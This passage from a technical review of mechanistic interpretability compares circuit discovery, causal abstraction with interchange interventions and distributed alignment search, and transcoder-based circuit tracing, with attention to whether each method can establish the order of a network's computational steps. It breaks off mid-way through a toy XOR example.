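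Chen and colleagues say their result is different because their sheaves are "already present and active during standard model operation". Their experiments don't establish this, because they set everything outside a sheaf to zero, and backups would take over under such a severe ablation. To show that two sheaves are both active in a normal run, researchers would have to measure what each contributes while the rest of the network is working.

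### Circuits across examples and tasks

A circuit that explains one task may also appear in the explanations of many others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured how consistent and specific circuits are. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific if ablating it harms its own task more than other tasks.

The paper covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers took the top-scoring 10% of nodes as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained every node that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They used either whole components or single MLP neurons as nodes, and scored them with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

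| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit found in the task's circuit (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components were consistent but barely specific, and using neurons instead made the circuits specific but inconsistent. The same network therefore seems to have one stable mechanism or many shifting ones, depending on what the analyst counts as a node. Feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits in the one model where the researchers tested them.

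For circuits made of whole components, the scoring method affected a circuit's contents more than the task did. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, but the circuits EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the six tasks' circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. These may be real steps that the model takes on every task, but if so, they explain little about how it does any particular one. The circuits were generally not specific to their tasks, but addition was an exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

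The inconsistency of neuron circuits could mean a model solves different examples in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises the usual practice of finding one circuit per task because it ignores this possibility. Its method first groups examples that the model seems to process similarly, then finds a circuit for each group. Circuits from different variants of a task could overlap little and work poorly on prompts from the other variants.

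Chen and colleagues saw something similar on IOI. When they barred their search from using the three edges of their smallest sheaf, it could not reach 80% accuracy on the whole task. When they split the prompts by the order of the two names, the search found small sheaves that worked well without those edges. Some rival circuits may therefore be correct accounts of different prompts.

### One mechanism at a coarser level

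Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with different edges can be versions of one mechanism. They used a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and must answer D. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed condition, and ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

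In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.385, and circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366. But circuits worked almost as well on prompts from a different sample of the same band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions worked nearly as well as the full circuits.

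The edges found in all five conditions give some support to a common causal order. They involved unusually many attention heads of two kinds. Previous-token heads record which token came before each position, and induction heads use that record to find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed. The record has to exist before the induction heads can use it. Heads with the induction pattern also had stronger connections in the weights to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did.

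The other evidence for a shared mechanism reveals less about its steps. Two circuits can give the same answers on the same prompts and still compute them by different steps. Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. But this replacement transfers everything the model has computed at that position, so it shows that the bands lead to interchangeable states without showing that the model reaches those states by the same steps.

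Their tests can detect different mechanisms, at least in a simple case. The researchers trained small models to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. The models used different components for the two rules, and the tests correctly distinguished the two mechanisms.

The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide these differences. If they keep all the outgoing edges of its components, they include edges that the discovery method rejected. For the edges common to all five conditions, this looser test raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. A high score on it supports the choice of components but not the choice of edges between them.

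In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found much less agreement on IOI in GPT-2 small, even at a coarse level. Mahale varied seven choices, including the scoring method, the ablation and the measure of performance, and obtained 7,561 circuits. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers. Agreement on their functions was barely above chance, at 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

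The low overlap is partly due to differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and about a third had only 10. A circuit of 10 edges can overlap by at most 0.1% with one of 10,000. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the main layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The functional disagreement also suggests that many of the circuits do not reproduce the model's behaviour, so it is better evidence that reasonable settings produce bad circuits than that one behaviour has thousands of good explanations.

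Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly held the method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale mostly changed the method, so the two results are compatible. A coarser description can also remove the order that researchers want to explain. The coarser description of the copying circuits still has two steps, but one broad enough to cover both XOR algorithms would include only the fact that the network computes XOR, without any order of steps.

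### Choosing between the candidates

Researchers could prefer the simplest of several explanations, but they would have to decide what counts as simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list three measures: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite a case in which two research groups gave apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model on the same task.

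Choosing the simplest circuit can also lead to the wrong one. The three-edge sheaf has the fewest edges of any account of IOI, but those edges do not work as a chain in the full model.

Stricter tests are more promising. Chen and colleagues ran another discovery method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives on IOI. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.064 when the circuits only had to get the task right, and 0.34 when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. In the ten-edge example, five edges alone would give the right answer but only half the lead, so they would fail a test that required the full lead.

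*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* tries to choose between circuits by also testing what lies outside them. In a tiny XOR network, the researchers swapped activations between a normal and an altered run, first in the circuit and then in the rest of the network. Several circuits scored perfectly on the first test, but a single set of neurons did best on the second.

Those neurons could still be connected in several ways, all with the same scores. The additional tests identified which neurons to include but not which of them act on which others.

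### Computation spread over groups

In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) objects that a graph of pairwise edges cannot represent the joint effects of groups of neurons, such as two neurons that feed an OR gate. Bleher therefore looks for links from groups of neurons to single neurons, by changing the input so that a group's activity gradually falls and recording which other neurons change with it.

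Bleher tested this on tiny networks that classify points by quadrant. In two networks built by hand, the method recovered the intended pathways, and the structures had at most 23 elements. Structures in trained networks had up to 365 elements, but those in untrained networks with random weights were similar in size. A large structure is therefore not evidence of a learned mechanism that pairwise circuits miss.

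The method can also suggest influences that don't exist. In one hand-built network, arrows ran in both directions between first-layer neurons and a later neuron that identified the quadrant. Activations in this network can't flow backwards, but the backward arrows appear because the method suppresses the later neuron by changing the input, which changes the first layer too. These arrows indicate that the neurons belong to the same representation, and reading them as causal steps would invent an order the network doesn't have.

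Distributed computation is also a problem for how researchers define explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid mechanistic explanation to identify a "step by step continuous causal chain". When an answer comes from many small parallel contributions, no single chain accounts for it, and a researcher who insists on one must leave out most of them.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

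*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that uniqueness matters if an explanation is meant to provide understanding, but may not matter if the aim is to predict or control a model. In Yavuz's experiment, for example, someone who only wants to reverse the model's preference could use either of two separate subsets of neurons.

Control does require specificity, however. Ablating a circuit of whole components to remove one ability would usually damage others about as much, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*

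Auditing needs agreement between analysts. Mahale considers a company that uses a circuit to meet the EU AI Act's requirement to document the logic of high-risk systems. Only 41% of the analyses produced the most common description of the IOI circuit, which gave its main layers and rough size, so a second auditor with different but defensible settings would probably file a different description.

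Claims about causal order also need more support than a circuit's usefulness. If one accepted circuit has an edge from A to B and another leaves it out, meeting the acceptance criteria does not show that the task depends on that edge. Both circuits could describe real parallel routes, but researchers would have to measure those routes in the intact model to find out.

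## Fitting an algorithm to a network's activations

In circuit discovery, a researcher starts from a network's parts and works out what they compute. In causal abstraction, the researcher first writes down an algorithm that could solve the task, then looks for activations that behave like its intermediate variables. The researcher has therefore fixed an order of steps before looking inside the network, and the test can only accept or reject that order.

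### Swapping intermediate results

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it computes (a + b) + c. This algorithm has one intermediate variable, S = a + b, and outputs S + c. To test the proposal, the researcher picks a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (10, 20, 30). S is 3 on the base input and 30 on the source input. With S set to 30, the algorithm outputs 30 + 3 = 33 on the base input. The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly hold S from the network's source run into its base run, and checks whether the network also outputs 33.

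This is an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the exact result. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches that prediction.

A rival algorithm, a + (b + c), has the intermediate variable T = b + c. With the same two inputs, it predicts 1 + 50 = 51. Swaps can therefore distinguish algorithms that give the same output for every ordinary input.

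Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define an alignment as a choice of activations for each variable, along with a function τ that translates their values into the variable's values. An algorithm A is an abstraction of a network N if, for every input x and every intervention that sets activations I to values i,

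τ(N(x; I ← i)) = A(τ(x); τ(I ← i))

In words, intervening in the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening in the algorithm. Real networks rarely meet this standard perfectly, so researchers use IIA to measure how close they come.

### Learning the activation directions

Earlier work looked for groups of neurons that matched each variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show how this can fail in a network that computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°:

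h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct on all four inputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm predicts that swapping p will give "true". But copying h₁ from the source gives h₁ + h₂ = 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If the researcher first rotates the hidden units back by 20°, the new coordinates are p and q themselves, and every swap gives the output the algorithm predicts. The network encodes p and q along directions that mix the two neurons.

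Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the rotation. A matrix R turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of these to each variable, swaps them and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network, until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. If a variable has a single activation direction v, of length one, the swap replaces the base activation with

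h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

The researcher also has to decide how many directions each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number too and applied it to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues reached 100% IIA on two tasks. In hierarchical equality, a network sees four objects and decides whether (w = x) = (y = z), which is true when both pairs match or neither does. The learned directions behaved like the two smaller comparisons, w = x and y = z. In the other task, a language model decides whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word. The directions there behaved like a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

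The researchers then found that they could split the entailment variable into a part for each word's identity, but could not split the equality variables this way. The activations in the entailment task therefore held the two words' identities separately, not the result of comparing them. The algorithm fitted to that task had scored perfectly but placed the comparison too early, at a point where the model had only stored the two words.

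### When both orders pass

The same thing can happen with addition. Suppose the network's hidden layer holds (a, b, c), and the output adds all three at once. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and swap in the first two units from a run on (10, 20, 30), the output is 10 + 20 + 3 = 33, as (a + b) + c predicts. Swapping in the last two instead gives 1 + 20 + 30 = 51, as a + (b + c) predicts. Both algorithms score 100%, although the network never computes either partial sum.

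Using a single direction doesn't help. If v mixes the first two units equally, the swap changes the hidden layer from (1, 2, 3) to (14.5, 15.5, 3), which again adds up to 33.

Now suppose the hidden layer holds (a + b, c). The algorithm (a + b) + c still passes, but its rival can't pass at this layer. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give the activations (3, 3), so no way of reading the layer can tell them apart, yet the rival predicts 51 for one and 52 for the other after a swap with the source.

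The score for (a + b) + c is the same in both networks, so it cannot distinguish them. The evidence for an order is the rival algorithm's failure. Many algorithms can pass, as in the tiny XOR network with 159 perfect mappings, so a researcher who tests only one learns little about the sequence of steps.

### Any algorithm fits if any map is allowed

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may recode a layer's activations with any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

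- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so no layer discards information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

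The theorem covers swaps in which the copied values come from real inputs, including runs with earlier swaps.

The proof constructs the recoding layer by layer. Countably many inputs can produce only countably many activations, but there are uncountably many real numbers, so the recoding can give each activation coordinates that each identify the whole activation. One coordinate is then enough to determine any variable the algorithm needs, and the spare coordinate fully records the base input.

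A swap combines a coordinate from the source with others from the base. When the two disagree, the combination matches no activation from a normal run, so the recoding can map it back to any unused activation. Uncountably many activations lead to each answer, and the proof uses one that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. For the addition task, the same procedure could make a swap give 33 or 51, depending on which algorithm the researcher had proposed. The recoding acts as a giant lookup table that selects the answer, and the network only has to output it.

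Only the fourth assumption concerns order, and it only excludes algorithms that need more successive steps than the network's depth allows. Both orders of addition satisfy it. The assumption that no layer discards information matters more. The layer that holds (a + b, c) violates it, so the rival failed there. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks usually satisfy this assumption. They proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights satisfy it with probability one. They also tested 1.28 million inputs in a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

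### Experiments with flexible maps

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent might not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: one that uses the neurons as they are, a linear one as in DAS, and a non-linear one made from a reversible neural network. They measured IIA on inputs held out from training.

On hierarchical equality, linear maps worked much less well in the last of the network's three hidden layers than in the earlier ones. This might suggest that the network makes the two comparisons early and has gone on to a later step by the last layer. Non-linear maps were nearly perfect in all three layers, so they gave no such evidence of where the network makes the comparisons.

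The most direct test of order used the task (P AND Q) OR (Q AND R), where P, Q and R each state whether a pair of objects match. One algorithm computes the two ANDs and then the OR. The other computes Q and (P OR R), then combines them with a single AND. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each algorithm, with its intermediate variables in the second layer, and tested both algorithms on both networks. The approximate IIA from the second layer onwards was:

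| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDs, then OR | ANDs, then OR | 1 | 1 |
| ANDs, then OR | OR, then AND | 0.75 | 1 |
| OR, then AND | OR, then AND | 1 | 1 |
| OR, then AND | ANDs, then OR | 0.65 | 1 |

Linear maps identified the right order in both networks, but non-linear maps could fit either order. In a network trained without being pushed towards either algorithm, the OR-first algorithm fitted better with linear maps, especially in later layers, while the AND-first algorithm fitted better with small non-linear maps in the second layer.

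Untrained networks provide a stronger check because they have not learned any steps to find. On hierarchical equality, non-linear maps still reached over 80% IIA on such networks. On IOI, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm whose one variable records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They also aligned the algorithm with trained versions of the two smallest models, which cannot do the task. These cases violate the theorem's last assumption, so the map must have supplied the ability that the network lacked.

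The largest model began to learn IOI at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave almost perfect IIA at every stage of training. A linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, though it was sometimes higher. Sutter and colleagues say this rough match inclines them towards linear maps, but they can't formally justify the preference.

Two results suggest that flexible maps succeed partly by memorising, as the lookup table in the proof does. When training and testing used different names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. On hierarchical equality, no map got much above chance for an algorithm whose only variable was a copy of the first object. With that algorithm, the non-linear map fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but fitted 1.28 million with at most 55%.

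### The dispute over dormant pathways

Restricting the maps to linear ones prevents the lookup-table trick, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that even a single activation direction can mislead. A swap along a direction has an effect if the direction differs between the two runs and can influence the output. Their worry is that a learned direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources:

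v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2

The disconnected part differs between the runs but has no effect downstream. The dormant part could change the output, but it has the same value in both runs.

For example, let a network with input x have three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output y = 2h₂ + h₃. In normal runs, only h₃ carries x to the output. Let the base input be x = 0 and the source input be x = 2. Swapping in the source's component along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally changes the hidden layer from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0). This raises y from 0 to 2, the same result as swapping h₃. The swap turns part of the difference in h₁ into a change in h₂, which affects y through a route that normal runs never use. Copying all of h₁ and h₂ from the source instead gives (2, 0, 0), and y stays at 0.

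Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small by applying DAS to IOI. The direction was in one MLP layer and seemed to carry the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the behaviour. They expect the problem to be common inside MLPs, which have many more hidden units than outputs and therefore many disconnected directions. They consider the residual stream less prone to it. DAS found a direction for the same information there, and further experiments on the mechanism supported that direction's role.

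Hase and colleagues found that edits to a model's facts work even in layers where tracing shows little effect. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping activations along one direction is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style weight edit. Such an edit could therefore work by opening a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition also counts intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, so the method for finding illusions would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

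The three-unit example shows why the definition is hard to settle. Let s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂. Then y = s − d + h₃, and in normal runs s and d both equal x. Described this way, s is a real route from input to output, but the route through d always cancels it. The small network with y = B − A has the same structure, and the route through B was plainly real there. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading, but they find it implausible that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a cancelling pair.

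Both descriptions of the example predict the same result for every possible swap, so swaps can't distinguish them. The practical question for causal order is whether the route changes the answer in a normal run, which we can test by copying the whole component. If a single direction has a large effect and the whole component has none, an arrow through that direction shows what an intervention can achieve, but the network's answer on those inputs doesn't depend on that route.

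### Implementation without explanation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but still defend the framework. They say a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of some reversible recoding of the network, and they are willing to allow any recoding. Every such recoding provides a way to control the network in the algorithm's terms, and they read the theorem's proof as a method for obtaining that control.

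Their example shows how much this definition permits. One circuit takes four binary inputs, compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. Another has a unit D₁ that compares the first pair and a unit D₂ that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on it. But if a researcher keeps D₁ and replaces D₂ with a variable that records whether D₁ and D₂ are equal, that variable is the comparison of the second pair. The recoded circuit is therefore identical to the first one, where D₁ is an intermediate step in computing the answer.

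To "set" the first comparison in the original circuit, the researcher has to change D₁ and also rewrite D₂ so that it ignores the first pair. The recoding adds an arrow that the original circuit lacks, from D₁ to the answer. This is the clearest case of a method introducing a sequence the network lacks, and it occurs without measurement error.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that many people would deny that the second circuit uses the two-stage algorithm. They think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation, not about implementation. A good explanation should predict what a system will do in new situations, and a contrived recoding is unlikely to help. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price falls within a range when the currency changes. They also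 knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks can.

The experiment with new names supports this criterion, since it separated a trained model from an untrained one. But the non-linear maps that fitted both orders of AND and OR also worked on new inputs of the same kind. Testing on new examples can therefore expose memorisation without revealing the order of steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard mean a broader kind of generalisation, such as from faces to arrows, which would be harder to achieve with the wrong order.

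They also cite the difficulty of learning the maps as evidence that the maps are contrived. The map for the algorithm that copies the first object was hard to learn, but Sutter and colleagues learned nearly perfect maps for most of the other algorithms.

### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without proposing what that algorithm is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. If maps were unrestricted, the theorem would imply that almost all algorithms for a task are equivalent in this sense, so the definition also needs a limit on what counts as an implementation.

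Their test makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour. The variants are assumed to still use the same algorithm. The test then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. Similarity is measured by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. The score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants and 1 if it is closer only half the time, as would happen if the two networks were indistinguishable.

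Sun and Toneva hand-coded six transformers to detect whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to find duplicates. With 100 variants of each, pairs of different sorting methods averaged a score of 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting method averaged 0.01. All the variants were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone could not have distinguished them.

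On IOI, they compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, which earlier studies had found to use different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, two of the Pythia models also resembled a GPT-2 model to some extent.

This approach neither imports an order of steps from the analyst nor produces one. A score near 1 would let a researcher apply what is known about a small model's steps to a larger one, but any mistake about the small model's order would carry over. The method also depends on circuit discovery to decide which parts are safe to alter, so choices about ablation and cutoffs can still affect the result.

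## Circuit tracing with a replacement model

Unlike causal abstraction, circuit tracing doesn't need a researcher to propose the steps in advance. Researchers copy the network, replace the parts that are hardest to interpret with a component made of interpretable features, and trace how those features influence one another on a single prompt. The trace describes the copy exactly, but the original network may not take the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues call the extent to which it does mechanistic faithfulness.

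### Building the replacement model

MLPs are the hard parts to trace. Their neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and how a neuron reacts to one input depends on all its other inputs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that moving from sparse autoencoders to transcoders was a major change. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from those same activations. If the reconstruction is accurate and the features make sense, the features are a valid description of what the activations contain. A transcoder models a computation, so it can give the right output by the wrong steps.

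Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a⁽ˡ⁾ = JumpReLU(E⁽ˡ⁾x⁽ˡ⁾)

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = D⁽¹→ˡ⁾a⁽¹⁾ + D⁽²→ˡ⁾a⁽²⁾ + … + D⁽ˡ→ˡ⁾a⁽ˡ⁾

Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the residual stream at layer l, a⁽ˡ⁾ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ is the predicted MLP output. The encoder weights E determine what a feature responds to, and the decoder weights D determine what it writes. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises

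Σₗ ‖ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ − y⁽ˡ⁾‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where y⁽ˡ⁾ is the real MLP output and Dᵢ is all of feature i's decoder weights joined into one vector. The first term penalises inaccurate predictions and the second penalises active features. Because tanh levels off at 1, the second term comes close to counting them. Nothing in this loss rewards the transcoder for computing the output the way the network does.

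The researchers trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

The replacement model is the original model with all its MLPs replaced. The two models had the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest predictions do not inflate this figure. The models' predictions differed on the other prompts because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the errors compound.

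### A linear graph for one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which differs from the general one in three ways:

- At each layer and token position, a constant error term adds back whatever the transcoder missed.
- The attention patterns stay fixed at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.
- Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, divides by the same numbers as in that run.

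The local model then matches the original's output exactly, but this is not evidence that the two models take the same steps. The outputs would match even if the transcoder always output zero, because the error terms would then contain the MLPs' entire outputs.

The three changes also make the interactions between features linear. With its pattern fixed, an attention head outputs a fixed linear combination of its inputs, and normalisation only multiplies by a constant. The transcoder's features replace the MLPs' nonlinear neurons. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold, so a feature's input before the threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

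The attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines an edge's weight as the effect of the source on the target that no other node mediates. For two features s and t, this is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the virtual weight between them. The virtual weight adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. If s has an activation of 2 and the virtual weight is 0.5, s contributes 1 to t's input.

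Dividing credit for a sum is easy, but dividing credit for a product such as x₁·x₂ requires the analyst to choose a rule. The network still contains products, and the graph is linear because the analyst has decided which factors to hold fixed. For example, an attention head's output is the content it copies multiplied by how strongly it attends to that content. Freezing the attention gives the content all the credit, just as the baseline (0, 1) gave x₁ all the credit because x₂ was already 1.

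### Pruning and grouping

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and edges 500-fold, while reducing the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. They call these thresholds arbitrary. On one acronym prompt, the default left 55 nodes, while other settings left between 27 and 236.

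Influence scores use absolute values, so they include routes that cancel out, which a test of net effects would miss. In the small network with B = max(0, A) and y = B − A, y receives +2 from B and −2 directly from A when A = 2, so each edge gets half of the influence on y. Since B depends only on A, A's total influence is ½ + ½ = 1, the highest possible score, even though raising A to 3 leaves y at 0. A high influence score therefore means that a node takes part in the computation, but not that the output depends on it.

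Ameisen and colleagues then group features by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and all promote the same later features, so the researchers combine them into one box in the diagram. The simplified diagram therefore depends on their choices in training the transcoder, pruning the graph, and grouping features.

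### Testing a graph on the original network

Researchers can test the method's graphs by suppressing features in the original network, and this is the best argument for the method. Some tests bear directly on causal order. When the research model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", its graph has two parallel routes, one from the words about playing a sport and one from the name. Suppressing either route strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other route. A method that always produced a single chain would not have found the two routes.

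Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 also has parallel routes, one that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit route and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have made the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91.

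Part of the order in the addition graph follows from a mathematical argument. Suppose a feature computes a weighted sum of its inputs and is active when the sum passes a threshold. Write p(x + y) for how far the feature is above its threshold on the problem x + y. Then

p(1 + 4) + p(2 + 3) = p(1 + 3) + p(2 + 4)

since both sides contain the same four numbers in the same positions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No such feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate numbers. The graph has an intermediate step of the kind this requires, made of features for pairs such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". The argument shows that some intermediate step is necessary, but not that the network uses these particular features.

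In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature and compared the effect on later features with the graph's influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72. Influence scores also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its direct edge to the output did, which suggests that the multi-step paths contain real information.

When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. But the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers, so long chains are less trustworthy than short ones.

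Several choices in the design of the tests also make success more likely. Suppose a graph indicates that A excites B and B excites C. Suppressing A in the original network is almost certain to reduce B, because the experiment keeps the attention patterns fixed and so measures nearly the same linear effect as the edge. Only the change in C is a real test. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero did too little. One group in the acronym graph had a clear effect only at −5 times its normal activation.

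### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known chain comes from a companion paper on Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph shows two steps, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The second step evidently uses whichever state the first step supplies. This is good evidence for the order of the two steps, though it does not rule out another route directly from Dallas to Austin.

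The chain also appears with a different method. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes very similar two-step circuits in Haiku and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Researchers had traced individual neurons in Llama, so the chain is unlikely to be an artefact of training a transcoder.

A joint review by five research organisations, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, reports that several groups have reproduced many of the original findings in smaller models. It compares attribution graphs to "execution traces", which record what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model gets from Dallas to Austin on one prompt, but it doesn't directly show how the model stores facts in general.

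### Steps the transcoder skips

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter chains than per-layer transcoders, which predict each MLP's output only from that MLP's own input. The average path had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Ameisen and colleagues consider this an advantage because successive layers often just strengthen the same feature, and a single feature that writes to all of them is easier to interpret.

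But they also found a case where the shorter, cross-layer graph may leave out real steps. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the research model should answer "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over successive layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement, so it omits real steps if the reinforcement also happens in the original network.

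A toy network shows that erasure can occur even when the transcoder's predictions are perfect. Researchers set the weights by hand so that the network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1)

g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1)

Either e or f is 1 if a and b differ, and either g or h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer combines them:

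i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

so i is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network needs both steps, since cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer.

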